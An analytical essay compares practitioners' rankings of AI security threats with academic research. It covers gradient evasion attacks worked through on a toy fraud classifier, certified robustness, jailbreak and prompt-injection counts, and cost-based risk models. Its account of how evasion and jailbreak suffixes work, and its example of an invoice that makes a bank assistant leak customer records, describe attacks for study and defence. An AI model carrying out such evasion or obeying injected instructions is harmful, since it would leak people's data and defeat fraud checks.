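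Anjuna, the survey's sponsor, promotes it in *When Your AI Agents are Making Decisions Within Today's Security Framework* (2026) with the figure that 41% of respondents have confirmed AI-related security incidents or are unsure whether any occurred. This adds the 20% who reported an incident to the 21% who didn't know. Nearly a third of the people surveyed skipped the question.

In Thales' report, 70% of respondents placed rapid change in the AI ecosystem among their top three AI-related security risks. In the press release, *AI the New Insider Threat Facing Organizations* (2026), Thales instead wrote that 70% "cite AI as their top data security risk", and it gave the figure as 61% in the version on the news service Business Wire. Choosing the pace of change as one of three worries about AI is very different from ranking AI above every other risk to data. The report's figure is also puzzling,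 because the percentages for the eight options add up to 354%, and the total could not exceed 300% if each person chose three.

Organizations with no product to sell also make errors when they report survey results. The World Economic Forum wrote that 87% of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the "fastest-growing cyber risk", though its question asked only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same. ITPro's *Supply chain and AI security in the spotlight for cyber leaders* (2026) then reported that just over a third of respondents had experienced data leaks linked to generative AI, but that figure was the share who were most concerned about such leaks.

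Sponsorship probably doesn't explain why data leakage ranks so high. Data leakage also came first in the Forum's survey and second on the OWASP list, where the incident record supported the vote, and Anjuna sponsored neither. Sponsors and survey designers can affect the size of a figure more easily than its rank, through the wording of the options and the number of choices allowed. The order of the alliance's results is therefore more trustworthy than the 61%, and the alliance advises readers to treat its numbers as "directional indicators".

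## What attack papers study, and why

Academic researchers have spent much of the past decade studying evasion, which few of these practitioners named as their main worry. A model with only three inputs is enough to show how a gradient-based attack finds a change to those inputs that makes the model's output wrong.

### How a gradient attack works

Suppose a much simplified version of the bank's fraud classifier looks at three features of each payment, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds up the results and blocks the payment if the total is above zero. A payment with the features 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores

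2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5

so the bank blocks it. Now suppose a thief knows the weights and can move each feature by 0.1. The thief should lower the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The features become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0, the score becomes

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.1

and the payment goes through. There are eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that flips the decision. A thief who chose directions at random would succeed one time in eight, and the odds usually get much worse as the number of features grows.

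In a linear model like this one, the weights are also the derivatives of the score, or its gradient. A neural network has no single list of weights for its inputs, but the algorithm that trains the network can also compute its gradient at any particular input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

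Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by ε, which was 0.1 in the example. The formula has a plus sign because the attacker wants a higher loss, which for a fraudulent payment means a lower fraud score.

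The attack works on images because tiny changes add up. A small photograph might contain 150,000 colour values. If a linear model gives them weights with an average size of 0.01, moving each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, can change the score by 150,000 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9, without any visible difference. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable.

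For a linear model, one step is the best possible attack of its size. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version with many small steps, called projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Each step has size α, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. The projection Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. For several images, the team restarted this attack from 100,000 random points nearby and found the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

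They also put attack and defence into one formula. The defender looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the resulting examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the team's best model still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

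The limit ε is meant to keep the altered image looking the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues called for better measures of visual similarity, but even this crude limit makes sense for images. It is harder to justify for card payments, because nobody has to mistake the altered payment for the original.

### Proving that no attack exists

The 46% figure shows only that one attack failed on those images. Researchers have often broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests. This led others to look for certified robustness, a proof that no change to the input within a stated size can alter a model's output.

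The proof is easy for the three-feature classifier. If no feature moves by more than ε, the score can fall by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1), or 6ε. The score starts at 0.5, so changes smaller than 0.5 ÷ 6, about 0.083 per feature, cannot flip the decision. The thief succeeded because 0.1 is above this limit. The proof covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, but it offers no protection against a thief who can change the first feature by 0.3.

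One approach for neural networks is to bound how fast the output can change. If the score never changes by more than a constant K, called a Lipschitz constant, times the straight-line distance the input moves, a score of f is safe within a distance of |f|/K. In the example, K is √(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 3.74, which gives a safe distance of 0.134. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound can be far too pessimistic. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, so a score of 0.5 would be provably safe only within a distance of 0.0005.

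Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from layers whose constant is 1. Their models have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier models of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they raised by up to eight percentage points the share of images that a model of this type gets provably right.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different approach that works with any classifier. They make many copies of the input, add random noise to each one and let the classifier vote. A small change to the input shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no change shorter than R can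 alter the result:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker with this budget could change one pixel by 163 or a thousand pixels by about 5 each. The true probabilities are unknown, so the defender estimates them by sampling and accepts a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

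Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet images, using a model that was right 67% of the time when nobody attacked it. For a radius of 3, they could certify only 12% of images, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

This line of research is still active. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster on ImageNet than the leading methods but certifies fewer images. Those methods rely on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

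### Counting the papers

Apruzzese and colleagues screened all 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 to see how much security research dealt with problems like these. They found 88 that proposed attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two team members read each paper separately, then compared their answers.

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 88 |
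|---|---|
| Focuses on an attack rather than a defence | 72% |
| Mainly concerns evasion | 52% |
| Tests only deep learning | 89% |
| Runs experiments on images | 63% |
| Runs experiments on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Runs experiments on a real system | 20% |
| Makes no mention of economics | 27% |

The team did not record which attacks used gradients, so the 52% is not the share of papers on gradient attacks. It includes a paper that used light from commercial projectors to fool object detectors, and another that relied on knowledge of speech to attack a voice-recognition system its authors could not query. The team noted that gradient-based methods may fail on some older kinds of model, such as decision trees, which have no gradients to compute. Papers that test only neural networks do not encounter this problem.

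The mix of attacks was already changing. Evasion's share of the papers in the team's list fell from 57% in 2019 (13 of 23) to 49% in 2021 (20 of 41). Poisoning rose from three papers in 2020 to eleven in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues conjecture that researchers were responding to the Microsoft interviews of 2020, in which poisoning ranked first. That is possible, but nine of the eleven papers appeared at a single conference, and their authors would have had little time to react.

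The share of papers with experiments on images also fell, from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021. Images are probably popular largely because anyone can download a standard set, train a model on it and attack that model without asking permission. In more than 80% of the papers, the researchers attacked models they had made themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that researchers have trouble getting permission to experiment on commercial systems.

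### From images to jailbreaks

Gradient attacks also work on language models. An attacker cannot change a word by 0.1, as they could a pixel value, but can use the gradient to find promising replacements and test them one by one. The best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023), searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when the attacker adds it to the request. It is a jailbreak built on much the same idea as the attacks on images. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found this attack in 376 papers, under 29 names.

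Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract every named attack from 932 papers on language-model security published between early 2023 and early 2026. The model then sorted the attacks by type. People who checked 200 of the classifications agreed with 92% of them.

| Type of attack | Papers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | Getting past a model's safety training, along with some abuse of agents and tools |
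| Prompt injection | 192 | Instructions placed in web pages, files or other outside data |
| Information disclosure | 55 | Extracting system prompts, training data or details of the model |
| Service disruption | 49 | Running up computing costs, or making the model slow or unreliable |
| Decoding manipulation | 44 | Interfering with how the model chooses its next word |

A paper counts towards a category if it discusses an attack of that type, even one from earlier work, so a study of prompt injection that describes a well-known jailbreak counts in both rows. The 712 papers counted under jailbreaking, three-quarters of the total, can therefore include papers that are mainly about other attacks. The definitions also raise the jailbreak count, because Iyer and colleagues count only indirect attacks as prompt injection, and direct ones mostly fall under jailbreaking.

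The papers came from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language-model applications and has not published its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against the references of a separate survey of attacks on AI agents, and found only eight of the 26 attack papers that should have been there. If the database over-represents popular subjects such as jailbreaks, research on everything else would look scarcer than it is. Iyer and colleagues argue the reverse, that neglected subjects must be even more neglected than the counts suggest. Attacks on agents in particular may be more common in the literature than the database suggests, though only a very lopsided database would account for the whole gap between 712 and 192.

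The counts also leave out all attacks on training, including poisoning and backdoors. The software found 414 types of these attacks in the same papers, but the team excluded them because they require a different threat model. So the results can't show whether researchers have neglected the attack that practitioners feared most in 2020.

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the distinct attacks by what the attacker wants. An attack counts as bypassing safety training if success means getting the model to produce harmful text, and as hijacking if success means getting it to do something, such as call a tool or write a file. The share of attacks aimed at bypassing safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, though the number of such attacks kept growing. The share aimed at hijacking systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. The 2023 figures cover attacks from only 42 papers, but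 the shift is plausible because companies have since connected many more models to tools.

Ready-made tests may help explain why so much work goes into jailbreaks. A researcher with a new jailbreak can run it on HarmBench, a public benchmark with 510 kinds of harmful behaviour, and report a success rate that others can compare with their own. Iyer and colleagues checked six public benchmarks and found that none tested service disruption, although one published attack makes models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while still giving correct answers. A researcher who wanted to study service disruption would first have to decide how to measure it. The causation could also run the other way, with benchmarks appearing where many researchers already work.

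### Why attack papers outnumber defence papers

Nearly three-quarters of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted were about attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that academic incentives push researchers towards attacks. Zhang collected the references of 16 systematisations of knowledge, which are reviews of research in an established area. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

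That overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews happened to exist. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. One review of attacks on models whose internals are hidden cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, and leaving it out would lower the ratio to 1.1. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and leaving out only that one would raise the ratio to 1.9. Some classifications are also open to dispute. Zhang counts techniques that help people avoid face recognition as attacks, though the people who use them may see them as a defence of their privacy.

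Attack papers outnumber defence papers at all four security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, by 189 to 90 in total, or 2.10 to 1. At AI conferences the count is close to even, at 332 to 297. Several of the largest general AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, have slightly more defence papers, but attack papers dominate at computer vision conferences, by more than four to one at CVPR.

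Zhang offers several reasons why attacks might be easier to publish, including novelty. A researcher can contribute by showing that a new model fails in some way, and every new language model provides another target. A defence, by contrast, has to keep working after attackers have studied it and adapted. Apruzzese and colleagues also say that the field usually regards attack papers as more novel.

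Another reason is that an attacker needs only one example to prove a claim. The thief proved that the bank's classifier could fail by finding a single set of features, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0, whereas the certificate had to cover every change within its limit. Attackers can also choose favourable conditions. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data, and some attacks reconstruct the data from those updates. Zhang points out that these attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, but reviewers expect a defence to work in more realistic settings too, without making the model much less accurate.

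Attack papers also make better stories, because they show that people were wrong to trust a system. A defence paper usually reports that a method withstood every attack the researchers tried, and the next paper may break it. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, so the published record may contain fewer defences than companies use.

These explanations are plausible, but Zhang's counts are not enough to test them. To learn whether reviewers prefer attacks, one would need to know how many papers of each kind researchers submitted and how many the conferences rejected. The difference between security and AI venues might come from reviewers' tastes, or from researchers sending attacks to security conferences and new training methods to AI conferences.

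There is some evidence that reviewers let weak evaluations through. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences for nine methodological pitfalls, such as failing to identify the exact version of a model or testing one model and drawing conclusions about another. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. But the count can't show that reviewers are more lenient with attacks, because it doesn't separate attacks from defences and about half of the papers used language models as security tools rather than testing the models' own security.

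Zhang also considers the view that the imbalance is healthy. Researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defence designed too early may guard against the wrong thing. Attack research can also show that a threat is less serious than people thought, as one of the reviews did for the reconstruction attacks on federated learning. Zhang replies that if the imbalance came from the field being at an early, exploratory stage, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. It then narrowed, which Zhang attributes to the time it takes for reviews to cite new work.

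The reply is convincing for evasion of image classifiers, which researchers have studied intensively since 2014. It is less convincing for agents that use tools, because companies keep giving them new abilities, which create new ways for them to fail. Zhang accepts that some areas may still need more attack research than others.

Another objection is that more defence papers would not help, because existing defences are too expensive or awkward to deploy. Protecting a chip against someone who measures its electrical activity may require new hardware, which a university group can propose but is unlikely to manufacture. Zhang accepts much of this and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what works. But if companies solve these problems only in private, other defenders can't learn from the solutions and independent researchers can't test them.

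## How to compare a threat ranking with a body of research

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Evidence supports both claims, at least for the years before ChatGPT. But the amount of research on an attack and practitioners' concern about it are different measures, so interpreting a difference between them takes some work.

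A threat ranking comes from people answering on behalf of particular organisations. At best, it reflects each organisation's expected loss, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, but it may just record the worries that came to mind first. A count of papers reflects what many researchers found worth studying and managed to publish, which depends partly on what there is to attack. Zhang cites a surge of papers on membership inference against language models after the GPT models appeared, which could have happened without any practitioner becoming more worried about such attacks.

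A mismatch is a difference between a threat's place in practitioners' rankings and its share of published papers, once both lists use the same categories. Calling a mismatch an error requires evidence that practitioners have misjudged their risks or that moving research effort from one threat to another would prevent more harm. Stolen passwords might deserve first place in a bank's ranking and still need few new papers, because the bank already knows how to address them but hasn't done so. Agreement between the lists would be only weak evidence that the priorities are right, since researchers and practitioners could be following the same headlines.

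### Outcomes and techniques

Suppose malicious instructions hidden in an invoice make a bank's AI assistant email customer records to a stranger. A researcher would classify this as prompt injection, while the bank's compliance officer would report a data leak. Both labels are correct, because the first names the technique and the second names the outcome.

Suppose, for example, that 100 practitioners each name one worry, and someone sorts 100 papers by subject. Fifty practitioners say "data leakage" and 20 say "prompt injection", while 10 papers are about leakage and 40 are about injection. When asked for details, 15 of the practitioners worried about leakage say they had injected instructions in mind, and the other 35 say they were thinking of careless staff and badly set permissions. Of the 20 worried about injection, 10 feared a leak and 10 feared unauthorised payments. Of the 40 injection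 papers, 30 test whether an attacker can get data out, and all 10 leakage papers extract data by querying a model.

| Grouping | Category | Practitioners | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Data leakage | 50 | 10 |
| | Prompt injection | 20 | 40 |
| | Everything else | 30 | 50 |
| By outcome | Confidential data gets out | 60 | 40 |
| | Something else goes wrong | 40 | 60 |
| By technique or cause | Prompt injection | 35 | 40 |
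| | Careless staff or badly set permissions | 35 | 0 |
| | Querying a model to extract data | 0 | 10 |
| | Everything else | 30 | 50 |

The gap between what practitioners fear and what researchers study depends on how threats are grouped, even when the people and papers stay the same. With the original labels, leakage seems to get 40 percentage points less attention from researchers than from practitioners. Grouping threats by outcome halves that gap. Grouping them by technique almost removes the difference over prompt injection and shows that the real gap is over careless staff and permissions, which a researcher in adversarial machine learning may not consider part of the field.

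The published surveys don't allow a proper comparison between a threat ranking and a body of research, because respondents who fear data leakage are rarely asked how they expect the data to get out.

Research terms mix outcomes and techniques too. Elsewhere in cybersecurity, evasion means getting past a detector by any method. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to use the word only for the attacker's goal. The gang that plants a backdoor in the bank's fraud classifier poisons the data so that its later payments evade the classifier. Under Apruzzese and colleagues' definition, some papers on poisoning would also count as papers on evasion, and some of the practitioners' 2020 votes for poisoning would also count as votes for evasion. The number of such votes is unknown because the published results don't show what respondents thought the attackers wanted.

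### What a threat costs

Even with matching categories, a ranking needs a scale, and Apruzzese and colleagues propose one based on risk. The designer of a system first makes a rough estimate of how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The designer combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, then works out the cost of a defence and decides whether the risk justifies it. A very damaging attack may not justify a defence if attackers would gain too little from it to cover their costs.

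In a review of 88 conference papers, 57% tried to measure the resources an attack or defence requires, but often left out people's time and expertise. A specialist may spend three weeks making an attack work before a rented machine can compute an adversarial example in seconds.

Here is an invented company with two risks, for which a defence that halves either one costs $20,000 a year.

| | Data leakage | Evasion |
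|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 30% | 1% |
| Damage if it happens | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving from halving the risk | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Price of the defence | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net gain from buying it | $10,000 | −$15,000 |

Evasion would do more damage if it happened, but leakage has six times the expected loss, so the company should buy the defence against leakage and spend nothing on evasion. Its security manager could still truthfully put either threat first, depending on whether the ranking is by damage or expected loss. The Microsoft vote was closer to a question about damage, so it may not show where the respondents would have spent money.

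The same people can produce different lists when the question changes. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society rank areas of security work by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, and a public collection of guidance and tools as most cost-effective. Four of the six most cost-effective areas were not among the ten most important. One of those four was a set of specifications for red-teaming, or simulated attacks. The paper discloses that several of its authors sell red-teaming through their company, Irregular. These experts ranked remedies rather than threats, but a threat ranking can also depend on how the question is worded.

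The effort an attack takes also explains an argument on Twitter in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the AI group of the security company Sophos, posted that adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, largely agreed but thought such attacks could still reveal blind spots. Konstantin Berlin, head of Sophos AI, asked why anyone would put this attack first when plenty of more common attacks already got through. He added that the optimisation takes a criminal little effort, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. Biggio replied that his group had wanted to show that some models that learn directly from a file's bytes were insecure, and had never tried to beat a complete antivirus product.

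Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the two sides "are not talking about the same thing". Berlin was thinking of large-scale attacks, while many papers assume a subtle attacker with a particular target. Sophos could therefore be right to give adversarial examples a low priority even if Biggio is also right to publish on them.

### What no single company will buy

The invented company won't pay $20,000 to save $5,000. Now suppose 1,000 companies face the same risks, and a researcher finds a way to halve their risk of evasion at no cost to them. The research saves $5 million a year, even though each company was right to rank evasion below leakage and to refuse to buy a defence against evasion.

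This is a good reason not to treat practitioners' rankings as a research agenda, but it doesn't show that researchers should prefer evasion. If all 1,000 companies have bought their defence against leakage and each still has an expected loss of $30,000 a year, a free method that halved the remaining risk would save $15 million a year, three times as much as the work on evasion. The case for evasion would then have to be that research on it is more likely to succeed. If the remaining leaks come mostly from careless staff, a research project on leakage might have a 10% chance of success, compared with 50% for evasion. The expected savings would then be $1.5 million a year for leakage and $2.5 million for evasion. Neither surveys of what people fear nor paper counts contain information about these chances.

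The example also depends on the new method costing the companies nothing. If it cost each company $6,000 a year to run, none of them would have a financial reason to adopt it, and the $5 million would disappear unless someone else paid or a regulator required the method. Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in security measures that leading AI companies, which face attacks by foreign states, can't individually justify on commercial grounds. Their experts ranked partnerships between government and industry sixth for importance.

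A company's ranking can also leave out losses that fall on other people. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a company that sells a malware detector based on machine learning. An attacker evades the detector and locks a customer's files for ransom. If the customer pays, the vendor may lose almost nothing, because its contract or an insurer protects it. A customer who refuses may even pay the vendor to help recover the files. The vendor's reputation could suffer, but the vendor might still have good reason to rank evasion low, even though its customers would rank it much higher.

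Something similar may be happening with AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 21 systems in commercial use with academic proposals. The companies overwhelmingly relied on human participation, such as asking a user to approve an action, while researchers favoured automated protection. Eight academic papers proposed labelling information by how far an agent should trust it, but none of the 21 systems did this. The paper argues that experience has taught companies to trust human judgement more than the automated alternatives, and it rejects the idea that they are lazy or conservative. That may be true, but approval requests also require little effort from the company, because users supply the time and attention. Companies' use of them doesn't show which explanation is right.

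### Managing the risk without robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) extended the company's side of this calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argued that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily fool, because attacks on the average company's models are rare, robust models are expensive, and ordinary changes to the surrounding system can often reduce the risk for less money. They published a revised version of the argument in 2025.

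Their formula covers the cost of robustness in lost accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy the company gives up by switching to a robust model. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a mistake on an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. The two models cost the same when

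cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z) × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the cost of its training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, it avoids a net 0.0095 − 0.005 = 0.0045 mistakes per prediction. A mistake then has to cost at least 222 times the extra training cost per prediction to justify using the robust model.

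The result depends heavily on the two kinds of mistake costing the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, and give the example of a bad loan. An honest borrower may pay some of it back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. With unequal costs, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If a mistake on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, z rises from under one percentage point to about 48. The company would do better with a robust model that was right less than half the time, as long as its other mistakes did cost only a hundredth as much. So the formula doesn't rule out robust models. Its answer depends on p and cₐ, which few companies will know with any confidence.

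Raff and colleagues also judge how realistic each type of attack is against an average company. They call white-box attacks impractical because someone who already has the model and its data can usually do damage more simply. For example, an intruder in a hospital's network could alter a patient's record instead of altering a scan to fool the model that reads it. They consider poisoning unrealistic. They call model stealing and attacks on the privacy of training data "solvable" with existing tools, such as adding random noise to outputs to protect individual records. This leaves evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge as the only realistic reason to want a robust model.

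This almost reverses the usual account of the mismatch. If Raff and colleagues are right, researchers chose a more realistic type of attack than the poisoning that practitioners feared, although they often assumed the attacker knew too much. But the ratings are the judgement of Raff's team, and a bank or a social network could fill in the same table differently.

The proposed alternatives to robust models are mostly familiar security measures. A company can require customers to register before using a model, add fixed rules around it, or retrain it every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions, which helps to estimate p, the rate of attacks. If they check 300 predictions and find no attacks, the true rate is probably below 1%, assuming they would recognise an attack.

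Against poisoning, Raff and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature on each training record and its label, so that any later change can be detected. This would stop a database administrator from quietly relabelling the bank's old payments, but not a gang that makes odd payments to itself and never complains, because the bank would sign those records as legitimate. Raff and colleagues accept that attackers could still corrupt data at its source, but consider this much harder.

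The argument is weakest where it treats p as a fixed number, because attackers decide how often to attack. A company that fixes its passwords, permissions and payment rules but leaves its model alone gives criminals a reason to attack the model. Raff and colleagues concede that attacks on the model "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector" for a company that attends only to standard security, and they write that robustness belongs in long-term plans. They also make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products, so the bank with the fraud classifier should worry about attacks on its model now.

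The argument also supports only limited conclusions about research, because a company takes the lost accuracy and the training cost as given, while robustness researchers are trying to reduce both. If they succeed, buying will be worthwhile for more companies under the same formula.

### Putting the same questions to both groups

One could ask practitioners and researchers the same questions instead of comparing practitioners' answers with researchers' papers. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) summarises a survey about attackers' use of AI that did this. The survey's final version put the same 204 questions to 35 experts, 19 from industry or government and 16 from universities. They gave their own views rather than their employers'.

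The questionnaire covered more than 30 ways in which attackers might use AI, from imitating someone's voice to guessing passwords. Respondents rated each from 1 to 7 on the harm it could do, the attacker's profit from using AI, how achievable it was and how easily a defender could defeat it. The survey team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

threat = harm × ½(profit + achievability) ÷ ease of defeat

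A technique rated 0.8 for harm, 0.7 for profit, 0.9 for achievability and 0.5 for ease of defeat scores 1.28, and the team treated any score above 1 as a significant threat. Like the cost-driven assessment, the formula considers the attacker's motives, but it leaves out the cost of the defence.

Both groups ranked impersonation first, and their top tens shared six items. The academics ranked biometric spoofing, which includes fooling face and fingerprint recognition, second, while the industry group left it out of its top ten. The survey team suggested that academics know how unreliable the machine learning in these systems can be, whereas people in industry don't see physical break-ins as a major threat to their organisations. Evading intrusion detection was seventh on the industry list but absent from the academics' top ten, which suggests that evasion isn't purely an academic interest.

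Academics also saw more danger overall. Their average score was above 1 for all seven groups of techniques, while the average among industry respondents was above 1 for only four. Since everyone answered the same questions on the same scale, different wording can't explain this difference. Respondents may still have imagined different organisations or different dates. The survey team thought that people in industry were considering the present and academics the future.

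The detailed order is fragile. An earlier version of the survey had 22 respondents, and the two top tens shared only three items. The industry group ranked theft of AI models third in that version, but in the final version, with a dozen or so more respondents, it dropped out of the group's top ten.

The survey also predates the spread of language-model agents. According to the survey, AI would mainly help with the early stages of an attack, because it could not yet carry out attacks without human supervision. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* reports that, by 2025, academic prototypes built on language models also covered later stages, including gaining higher privileges and moving between machines inside a network.

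## Are practitioners missing real threats?

If practitioners rank an attack low only because they have never heard of it, their ranking is poor evidence about the danger. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* takes roughly this view. It states that attacks on machine-learning systems happen far more often than many practitioners realise, and that their awareness of the subject is generally low. For a blind spot of this kind to explain why practitioners and researchers have different priorities, three things have to be true:

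1. Practitioners do not know the attacks that researchers study.
2. Learning about these attacks would make practitioners more concerned.
3. Their new level of concern would match the real risk better than the old one did.

The argument depends on its last premise, which gets the least attention. An engineer might take a course on evasion and then spend a month protecting a sales-forecasting model that no outsider can reach. That engineer would know and worry more about attacks but would be worse at setting priorities.

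### Do practitioners know the attacks?

Many practitioners knew little about attacks on machine-learning models, at least before language models spread. In Microsoft's 2020 interviews, only five of the 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One respondent called conventional attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on models an "unknown unknown". Just under nine in ten organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper gives two different counts. Its introduction gives 25 of 28, while its findings give 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction may have counted those three as lacking tools.

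Many of the security analysts also expected standard libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to already be secure against these attacks. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a large company tests its code and fixes the bugs. But a library with no bugs can still train a model that is easy to fool, because the weakness is in what the model has learned. For example, the three-feature fraud classifier let a stolen card through even though its arithmetic was correct.

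*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 online survey that gave 83 practitioners the names and short explanations of four attacks, including poisoning and evasion. Each attack was familiar to more than half of them, but about a quarter (24%) had never heard of any. This may be an underestimate, because the survey's introduction said it was about security and privacy awareness, and the 94 people who finished it, out of 1,471 who opened the link, may have been unusually interested in the topic. The survey also gave every respondent an awareness score from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.39. The score is weaker evidence than the 24%, because 0 and 1 stood for the least and most aware people in the sample, so a group of experts could have had the same median.

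Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, avoided this problem by not mentioning security when they recruited. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers from the freelancing platform Upwork, and nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning. Only one tested models against such attacks before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. Several saw security as a separate field. Their companies' security training covered passwords and phishing, and none had come across attacks on models in an online course. One participant, who worked for a defence contractor and saw such attacks regularly, said the subject "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". However, freelancers are not typical of all practitioners, and several participants built models to forecast sales or property values, where an attacker may have little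 to gain.

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies, and five did not mention attacks on machine learning until asked. Participants' reports of their own knowledge were not a good guide to what they knew. One who reported high knowledge seemed to think of poisoning as a problem for neural networks in particular. Another, who reported none, correctly described model stealing, explaining that someone could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and train a model on them.

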